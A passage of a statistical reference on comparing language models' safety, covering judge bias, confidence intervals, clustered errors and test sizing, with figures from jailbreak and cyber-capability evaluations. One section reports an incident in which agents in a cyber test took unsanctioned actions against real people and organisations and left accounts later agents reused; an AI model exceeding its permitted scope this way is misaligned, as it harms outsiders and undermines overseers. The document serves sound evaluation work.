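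Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. With base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the next two values are 2.25 and 1.69, which gives a forecast p of about 0.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one attempt each would probably have found no failures.

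Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To avoid sampling millions of responses, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful answer.

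The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests from 900. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

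A smaller experiment in the same paper was closer to ordinary testing. It sampled at least 100 responses to each request and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

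When neither model fails, these forecasts could show which is safer, but only if the models' risks were far apart. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether the forecasts rank models by safety. Their closest test was predicting which of two models would write the more effective harmful request for a fixed computing budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

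The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as those the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so the accuracy of forecasts for billions of requests is unknown.

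## Rankings that change with the judge or the attack

The errors described so far are sampling errors, which shrink as an evaluator runs more prompts. If the judge misreads one model's responses more often than another's, it biases the comparison, and running more prompts doesn't reduce that bias. The confidence interval then narrows around the wrong value. In one experiment in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% confidence intervals based on the judge's uncorrected labels never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

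### One judge, twelve sets of instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions affects its labels. Six models responded once to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the same responses 12 times, with the instructions worded differently each time.

All 12 versions defined harm in the same way, as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to assess each response claim by claim and half to assess it as a whole. Within each half, some versions described the judge as an expert and others didn't. The study wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations. The table shows the share of responses labelled harmful under two of the expert versions, and the range over all 12:

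| Model | Claim by claim | As a whole | All 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% to 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 3.9% to 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% to 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 7.9% to 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 29.0% | 13.3% to 37.5% |

The wording affected the rates a great deal but the models' order much less. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings from two wordings was 0.89, so switching wordings typically changed the order of less than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every wording, and MiniMax had the lowest or joint lowest.

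The clearest reversal was in the middle. Sonnet had a lower rate than GLM-5 under nine wordings, a higher one under two and the same one under the last. The gap ranged from 7.2 points in Sonnet's favour to 1.8 points in GLM-5's, on identical responses. (Sonnet was also the judge, which could have biased its own result.)

The study also redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times, with replacement, and counted how often at least two wordings ranked a pair of models in different orders. This happened in 84% of redraws for GLM-5 and Sonnet, 68% for Kimi and Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, and 52% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax, although the study describes MiniMax's place as stable. These percentages are high partly because twelve wordings give 66 chances of a disagreement and redrawing the requests adds sampling error. On the original 400 requests, only two pairs changed order, GLM-5 with Sonnet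 and Kimi with Sonnet.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points between wordings. The study suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether, say, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the set, so this swing moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The swings in the other six categories could add at most 2.7 points in total. The swing for chemical and biological requests was only 4.3 points, but that isn't small compared with an average rate of 5.5%.

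The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is closest to the truth. Running more requests wouldn't show that either.

### Changing the attack

The order of two models can also depend on which attack the evaluator uses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. When another language model judged the responses, Qwen3 8B had a lower attack success rate than Vicuna 7B under seven of the eight attacks. One of those seven succeeded on 36% of requests for Qwen3 and 100% for Vicuna. Under the eighth attack, the rates were 50% for Qwen3 and 32% for Vicuna. With 50 requests, that last gap could be partly chance. If it is real, testing more requests would confirm it, but the evaluator would still have to decide which attack matters.

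The judge made an even larger difference in this study. The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One of the eight attack types ranked first under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the model judge, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's responses to this attack and found that 31 merely repeated the request, which keyword matching counts as a success even though it doesn't help an attacker.

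### How judge errors change the gap

Let p be a model's true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate f is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. The observed failure rate is then

s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p.

If s and f are the same for both models, subtracting B's observed rate from A's cancels the first f:

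observed gap = (s − f) × (true gap).

If s is greater than f, the judge is better than chance, and the observed gap has the same sign as the true gap but is smaller unless the judge is perfect. If s equals f, the expected gap is zero, and if s is less than f, the order reverses.

Suppose A's true failure rate is 4% and B's is 2%:

| Judge | A, observed | B, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.0% | 2.0% |
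| s = 90% and f = 5% for both | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| Same, but f = 8% for B | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| Same as the second row, but s = 45% for A | 6.6% | 6.7% |

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7. But if its false-positive rate on B's responses is above 6.7%, the order reverses and B looks worse. Its sensitivity to A's failures would have to fall from 90% to below 47.5% to have the same effect. False positives matter more because 96% to 98% of the responses are safe, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrong labels.

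A larger sample makes the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose the two models fail together on 1% of prompts and the judge's errors on their responses are independent. With f at 5% for A and 8% for B, the chance that B appears to fail more often than A is about 58% with 100 random prompts, 83% with 1,000 and 99.9% with 10,000.

Equal error rates are less harmful, but they still make the models harder to rank. In the second row, the judge's mistakes raise the share of discordant prompts from 4% to nearly 13% and shrink the gap. An evaluator would need about 4.4 times as many prompts to rank the models as reliably as with a perfect judge.

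### Do error rates differ in practice?

In a test of accuracy, one judge reversed the ranking of two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark the models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one cause of such bias. A judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge.

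*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to HarmBench requests. The judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the kind of request, and was often close to chance. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the study provides little evidence about how well judges recognise ordinary refusals.

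A high overall score for the judge doesn't rule out these differences. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' answers under six kinds of prompt. The scorer's overall F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt. Each kind had only 48 responses, and a statistical test didn't rule out equal rates. The reference labels also came from a language model. Even so, in a larger matched sample, the gap between two of the prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 according to the reference labels.

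### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and say that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

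1. Conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities.
2. Measurement validity: the observed rates are valid measurements of those probabilities.

They explain the first condition using the example of a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be unfair no matter how many patients they studied.

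A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the methods had different numbers of attempts. The first got 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second got a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a success rate of 98%, so the two rates can't show which method is more effective per attempt.

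The second condition covers both the prompts and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts about political activities in one published set and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. In their example of judge error, two systems both fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it misses more of the first system's failures and raises more false alarms on the second's safe responses, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

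### The case for a fixed protocol

A defender of ordinary safety tests can reply that a comparison needs only a consistent judge, not an accurate one. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. If both models get the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same judge, the judge's errors should affect both alike, and the formula for equal error rates shows that the ranking stays the same.

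The algebra is correct, but using the same judge doesn't guarantee the same error rates for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about efforts to standardise jailbreak tests. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often labelled one Claude model's safe responses as harmful, but rarely did so for other models.

On HarmBench too, at least one of the two wordings in the table probably had different error rates for GPT-4.1 and Kimi. Both models had a rate of 3.9% under the claim-by-claim wording, but under the other wording GPT-4.1 had 4.5% and Kimi had 11.6%. If each wording had the same error rates for both models, the equal scores under the first would mean that their true rates were about equal, so their scores under the second should also be about equal. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about 28 responses.

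The reply still holds if the judge's error rates on the two models differ, as long as the difference is small compared with the true gap. For failure rates of 4% and 2%, a false-positive rate 1.7 points higher on B's responses is enough to cancel the gap. For the jailbreak failure rates of 40% and 10% in the earlier example, the judge's false-positive rate on B's responses would have to rise from 5% to 33%. A large true gap is probably why DeepSeek came last under all 12 wordings. A fixed protocol can therefore support a claim that one model is much less safe than another on a given set of prompts, even when the measured rates are wrong. To rank two models that both rarely fail, the evaluator needs evidence about the judge's errors on each.

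### Correcting the judge with human labels

That evidence can come from people labelling a sample of each model's responses. The evaluator compares their labels with the judge's to estimate s and f, and then solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In the example where B's false-positive rate is 8%, it gives (8.4 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 4% for A and (9.64 − 8)/(90 − 8) = 2% for B.

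Each model needs its own estimates of s and f. Using A's estimates for both models would give corrected rates of 4% for A and 5.5% for B. B would then look 1.5 points worse than A, up from 1.2 points before the correction, although it is really 2 points better. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction with shared error rates also moved the estimate further in the wrong direction, from 12.7 points to 33.0.

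The correction also adds uncertainty, because s and f are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance. If q is the observed rate on n prompts, p the corrected rate, and the human-labelled sample has m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe responses, it is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

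The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating f and s. Dividing by (s − f)² makes all three larger, and much larger if the judge is poor.

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 prompts on each model and has 250 human labels per model, 200 for safe responses and 50 for unsafe ones. The standard errors of the 2-point gap, without any benefit from pairing, are:

| Method | Standard error of the gap |
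|---|---|
| Perfect judge, 1,000 prompts | 0.8 points |
| Corrected judge, s and f known exactly | 1.5 points |
| Corrected judge, s and f estimated from 250 labels per model | 3.3 points |
| Human labels on 250 random responses per model, no judge | 1.5 points |

The correction removes the bias but leaves a standard error larger than the gap. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would be 2.9 points, because the human-labelled samples stay the same size. The evaluator would do better to have people label 250 random responses from each model and ignore the judge.

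Lee and colleagues show that the correction helps most when about half the responses fail. At a failure rate of 2%, the judge must be right just over 98% of the time before the correction beats human labels alone. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses and can label an unlimited number of them.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the failure rate in a random human-labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate up or down if the judge's failure rate is higher or lower on the full set than on the sample. The weight on this adjustment falls towards zero if the judge is poor. In the example, with the best possible weights, this would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to about 1.35. In Fiedler's biology test, the method put the models in the correct order but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

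The results also depend on which responses are labelled. When Crayton checked mostly difficult cases, the reference labels confirmed 67% of the claims that the scorer had flagged under one prompt, compared with 96% in a balanced random sample. Labellers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated error rates then measure how often the judge disagrees with the labellers rather than how often it is wrong.

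## Agent tests with few runs or few tasks

Agent runs are so expensive that a safety comparison may use only ten runs per model. With so few runs, sampling error is large even if every label is correct.

### Six runs in ten against three in ten

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. A finished attack shows a dangerous ability, so it would count as a failure in a safety comparison.

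AISI gives no confidence interval for either count. An exact 95% interval is 26% to 88% for the Mythos checkpoint and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5.

Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. Nine of the 20 runs finished. If the model made no difference, those nine would be a random selection of the 20 runs, and the probability that x of them belong to Mythos would be

C(10, x) × C(10, 9 − x) / C(20, 9).

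The probability is 15.0% for x = 6, 3.2% for x = 7 and 0.3% for x = 8 or 9, which totals 18.5%. A split at least as uneven in GPT-5.5's favour is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. If two equally capable models finished nine runs between them, their counts would differ by at least three in more than a third of cases.

Mythos would have needed to finish nine runs to bring p below 0.05, as eight would give a p of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, calculated with a method by Robert Newcombe, runs from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 in Mythos's. The result is compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

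Other evidence suggests that Mythos is more capable. The same checkpoint finished AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished it before. If GPT-5.5 also had ten runs there and failed them all, an exact test that combines the two networks gives p = 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports large gaps between this version of Mythos and GPT-5.5 on newer benchmarks, where models are not yet near the maximum score. The order in AISI's test is probably right, but those 20 runs alone are weak evidence for it.

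More runs of "The Last Ones" would show which model finishes that network more often, but AISI would need more networks to show which model is better at attacking networks in general. It has only two, so it leaves them out of its estimates of how long a task models can complete.

### Four intervals for three successes in ten

The usual interval uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as following a bell curve around the true rate. For GPT-5.5, it gives 0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or 1.6% to 58.4%.

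The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but calculates the standard error differently. The normal approximation uses the observed rate. Wilson's method tries every possible true rate p, calculates the standard error at that p, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the solution is

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

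For 3 of 10, the centre is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384 = 35.6% and the half-width is 24.8 points, so the interval is 10.8% to 60.3%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, the "exact" interval quoted above, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For three successes in ten runs, its lower limit is 6.7%, the true success rate at which three or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which three or fewer successes would have that probability. The method guarantees that the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

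A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. A common choice is the uniform distribution, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after s successes in n runs is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the parameters are 4 and 8, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 10.9% to 61.0%.

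The four methods differ by only a few points here, but they differ much more when failures are rare. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2%. Binomial probabilities give the coverage of each nominal 95% interval:

| Runs | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

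The normal approximation does badly mainly because some samples have no failures. Its standard error is then zero, so the interval is 0% to 0%. With 50 runs and a true failure rate of 2%, 36% of samples have no failures. By 1,000 runs, the interval's coverage is about 95%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations of small tests of language models, where normal-approximation intervals are usually much too narrow. It recommends Bayesian and other alternatives. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples. Miller recommends intervals based on that theorem, but for tests with many questions.

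The uniform prior is also a poor choice for rare failures. After one failure in ten runs, the Bayesian interval starts at 2.3%, so it misses a true rate of 2%. This prior gives rates below 5% only a 5% chance, although most recent models fail that rarely on many safety tests. An evaluator with results from earlier models can choose a prior that favours low rates, but should say so, because with ten runs the prior strongly affects the result.

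A model's success rate on a single task remains uncertain even after five perfect runs. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and AISI averages newer models' results over five runs. If a model succeeds on a task in all five runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate on that task is 48% to 100%. The average over many tasks is more precise.

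The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better. With separate uniform priors, there is a 90% chance that the Mythos checkpoint has a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones". This is compatible with p = 0.37, because the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally capable, not the probability that they are equally capable. The 90% depends on the priors, which make large gaps plausible from the start. If earlier tests suggested that the two models were close, the probability would be nearer to 50%.

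### Counting runs instead of actions

In July 2026, some agents in an AISI cyber test went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | Actions |
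|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison should count runs rather than actions because actions within a run depend on each other. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned step may take several follow-up steps. If one Mythos run had produced all 17 of that model's actions and one Sol run had produced both of Sol's, the action counts would still be 17 and 2, but only 1 of 43 Mythos runs and 1 of 35 Sol runs would have gone wrong, which would be no evidence of a difference. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

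Counted by run, the rates are 21% for Mythos 5 (exact interval 10% to 36%) and 3% for Sol (0.1% to 15%). Fisher's test gives p = 0.02. A test that treated the 19 actions as independent would give p = 0.002, which overstates the evidence.

But p = 0.02 may also be too low, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. Suppose three of the nine Mythos runs that went wrong did so only because of what an earlier run had left behind. Without that influence, the counts would have been 6 of 43 and 1 of 35, and p would be 0.12.

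The runs also differed in difficulty. In some, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, but some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. If Mythos 5 had more of the faulty runs than Sol, part of the gap comes from the mix of runs, as with the prompt groups earlier. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

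### Rare failures in 90 cases per model

Even 90 cases per model can leave most of a ranking undecided. Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *PresenceBench*, tested how models respond to information about a user's state, such as how focused the user is. The test has no agent tasks, but its safety counts are as small as those in many agent tests. Human raters checked 360 cases for serious safety failures, such as telling a user with signs of a stroke to wait:

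| Model | Failures | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 of 90 | 8.9% | 3.9% to 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 90 | 3.3% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 90 | 2.2% | 0.3% to 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% to 4.0% |

DeepSeek's failure rate is four times Gemini's, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.10 for that pair. It gives 0.21 for DeepSeek and Claude, and 1 for Claude and Gemini. The clearest difference is between DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra, with p = 0.007. Four models make six pairs, though, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. Multiplying this p-value by six, a standard correction, raises it to 0.04.

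The intervals for those last two models overlap slightly, since DeepSeek's starts at 3.9% and GPT's ends at 4.0%. Two models can sometimes be told apart even when their intervals overlap. For both true rates to lie in the overlap, the same test would have to measure DeepSeek's rate well above its true value and GPT's well below, which is much less likely than either error alone.

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues are cautious about a similar result of their own. Models failed in 6 of 72 cases when they received the user's state and rules for adapting to it, and in 1 of 72 when they received neither. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. Fisher's test gives p = 0.116, which rises to 0.579 after correction for multiple comparisons. They treat the extra failures as a reason for further testing and do not claim that the rules reduce safety.

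Even these calculations may understate the uncertainty, because each model's 90 cases come from only 30 scenarios. A model that fails in one case may be more likely to fail in others from the same scenario.

### An exact test for shared tasks

Fisher's test assumes that the two models' results are independent. If both models run once on each of the same tasks, the exact McNemar test is usually a better choice because it uses the pairing.

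Suppose A and B each attempt the same 40 agent tasks once. A fails on 12, B fails on 5, and both fail on the same four. That leaves nine discordant tasks, eight that only A fails and one that only B fails. If the models were equally safe, each discordant task would be equally likely to go against either, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least eight heads in nine tosses is

(9 + 1)/2⁹ = 10/512.

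Doubling the one-sided p-value to include results equally uneven in the other direction gives p = 0.039. Fisher's test on the same 80 runs, with 12 of 40 and 5 of 40, gives p = 0.10 because it does not account for the overlap.

With five discordant tasks, the lowest possible p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which explains the minimum of six mentioned earlier.

Fisher's test is appropriate for the ten runs of "The Last Ones", which are repeated attempts at one task. McNemar's test requires paired results, and nothing links Mythos's third run to GPT-5.5's third run. An evaluator with several runs on each of several tasks also can't treat every pair of runs as a separate comparison. Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so the evaluator needs a method that accounts for the grouping.

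### Many runs on few tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models a total of 53,100 times, but on only 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Most models ran 45 times on each task, with three attempts for each combination of five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions) and three levels of reasoning effort.

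Gemini 4 Carbon failed at least one safety criterion in 20.6% of its 4,500 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.4%. The gap, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 11.1 points. If all those runs were independent, the gap's standard error would be 0.74 points and its 95% interval would be 9.6 to 12.6. The published interval is 6.4 to 16.1, more than three times as wide.

Koc and colleagues calculated that interval by resampling tasks. In general, the method works as follows:

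1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all of both models' runs on each task drawn, and calculate the gap between their failure rates.
3. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

This keeps runs on the same task together, so it shows how much the gap depends on which tasks are in the test. The result is about as precise as 400 independent runs per model. The interval is still well above zero because 100 tasks are enough to detect a gap this large.

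A clustered standard error makes the same adjustment with a formula. A cluster is a group of related results, such as all the runs on one task. Let s be the result of a run (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), s̄ the overall failure rate and n the total number of runs. As Miller gives it, the formula is

clustered SE = √(naive SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs, s and s′, in the same cluster. The product is positive if both runs fail or both succeed, and negative if only one fails. If runs on the same task tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error rises.

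Suppose a model runs ten times on each of ten tasks. It fails every time on two tasks and never on the other eight, so its failure rate is 20%. The naive standard error, which treats all 100 runs as independent, is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4.0 points. The standard error clustered by task is 12.6 points, the same as for a single run on each task, √(0.2 × 0.8/10). The nine extra runs per task added no information about how the model would do on new tasks.

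Real runs usually agree less than that. If every task has m runs and the correlation between runs on the same task is ρ, the clustered standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the naive one. With 45 runs per task, a correlation of 0.23 is enough to make the clustered standard error 3.3 times the naive one.

Miller found increases of this size in question-and-answer tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one Anthropic model, its naive standard error was 0.44 and its clustered standard error was 1.34, about three times as large. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. A safety test can have the same structure if it includes several versions of each harmful request or combines each request with several jailbreaks.

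For a paired comparison, the formula uses the differences between the two models' scores, so the standard error depends on how much those differences vary from task to task. In ShellBench, runs in the Claude Code harness failed safety criteria 3.0 points more often than runs in the Codex harness, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1. This interval is much narrower than the one for Gemini and Astra, although both come from the same 100 tasks. Each harness's average covers eleven models, and the difference between harnesses probably varied less from task to task.

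Even when the interval is narrow, a failed safety criterion may not mean that the model did something harmful. Some ShellBench runs left no files and failed every criterion of their task, including those for safety. Gemini left no files in about 13% of its runs in two of the harnesses. Excluding all runs that left no files, the gap between the two harnesses shrinks to 0.5 points (−0.4 to 1.3), and the gap between Gemini and Astra to 6.8 points (2.1 to 11.9). A reader who cares only about harmful actions would want the figures that exclude these runs.

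Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are only a handful of tasks, and with one task there is no variation between tasks to measure. An evaluator with few tasks can instead calculate each model's failure rate on each task, count the tasks on which each model has the higher rate, and apply the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's test to those counts. With six tasks, A would have to do worse on all six to reach p = 0.03.

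AISI's estimates for long cyber tasks rely on six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under a fixed limit on text processed, Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 completed five in every run. So only the sixth task could separate the two models, and more runs on the other five would be unlikely to change that.

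## Choosing a test size before the comparison

An evaluator can use power analysis to work out in advance whether 200 prompts, or ten agent runs, could show which of two models is safer. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, if that difference exists.

### Planning one test

Suppose a company's chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. The company uses model A and would pay more for model B only if B prevented at least 200 unsafe responses a month. The smallest difference in unsafe response rates that would change its decision is therefore 2 percentage points.

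The company then has to guess how often each model fails and how often both fail on the same request. Earlier tests suggest that A fails on about 4% of such requests, so B would have to fail on 2%. If both models fail on the same 1%, A alone fails on 3% and B alone on 1%, as in the earlier example with 40 and 20 failures. The variance of the paired difference is again 0.0396.

The company also has to choose two error rates. Testing at 5% significance means a 5% chance of claiming a difference between equally safe models. With 80% power, it has a 20% chance of missing a true gap of 2 points.

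The required number of prompts, n, depends on the variance, σ², and the gap, δ. The standard error is σ/√n.

1. If the models are equally safe, the observed gap varies around zero. To limit false claims to 5%, the evaluator claims a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap varies around δ. It passes the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.84 standard errors below δ.
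3. The distance from zero to δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n.
4. Solving for n gives n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

For the company, n is 7.85 × 0.0396/0.0004, or about 780 shared prompts. If the two models get different prompts, the variance is 0.058, the sum of the two models' variances, and each model needs about 1,140 prompts.

| True failure rates | Both fail | Shared prompts | Separate prompts, per model | Shared prompts, 90% power |
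|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 4% | 29 | 29 | 39 |
| 4% and 2% | 1% | 780 | 1,140 | 1,040 |
| 4% and 3% | 1.5% | 3,130 | 5,300 | 4,190 |
| 2.1% and 1.9% | 1% | 39,200 | 76,900 | 52,500 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 0.1% | 7,800 | 11,700 | 10,500 |

The two models at the start of this reference, which failed on 21 and 19 of 1,000 prompts, would need a test 39 times as large. The rates in the last row are a tenth of those in the second row, and the test has to be ten times as large because the variance falls by a factor of ten while the squared gap falls by a factor of a hundred.

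These sizes apply to claims about prompts of the same kind. If the company only wanted to know which model was safer on one full set of 1,000 prompts, the finite-population correction would reduce the required test size from 780 prompts to about 440.

A test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the size it was designed to detect, four times its chance of reporting a difference when none exists. That is a strange choice for a safety test if overlooking the more dangerous model does more harm than switching models unnecessarily. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more prompts.

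### Guessing the overlap

The number of prompts needed can change by a factor of three depending on how often the models fail on the same prompts. With failure rates of 4% and 2%, the company needs about 1,170 shared prompts if the models never fail together, and about 385 if A fails on everything that B fails on. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular tests. In this example, the company would need about 815 prompts at a correlation of 0.3, and 0.7 is roughly the highest correlation that the two failure rates allow. Results from two earlier models on the same safety test would give a better estimate of the correlation.

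*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a mistake that halves the calculated test size. The evaluator multiplies a figure that includes only one model's variance by 1 minus the correlation, but the difference between two models includes the variance of both. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the mistake gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

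Adding some prompts to the calculated size is also worthwhile, because the formula relies on a normal approximation. In Kotawala's simulations, the exact McNemar test had a median power of 76% where the formula predicted 80%.

Related prompts can add far more than that. Kotawala compared two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between them would take only 432 questions if the questions were independent. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and accounting for this raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

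### The smallest difference a test can detect

If the number of prompts is fixed, the evaluator can run the formula backwards:

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n.

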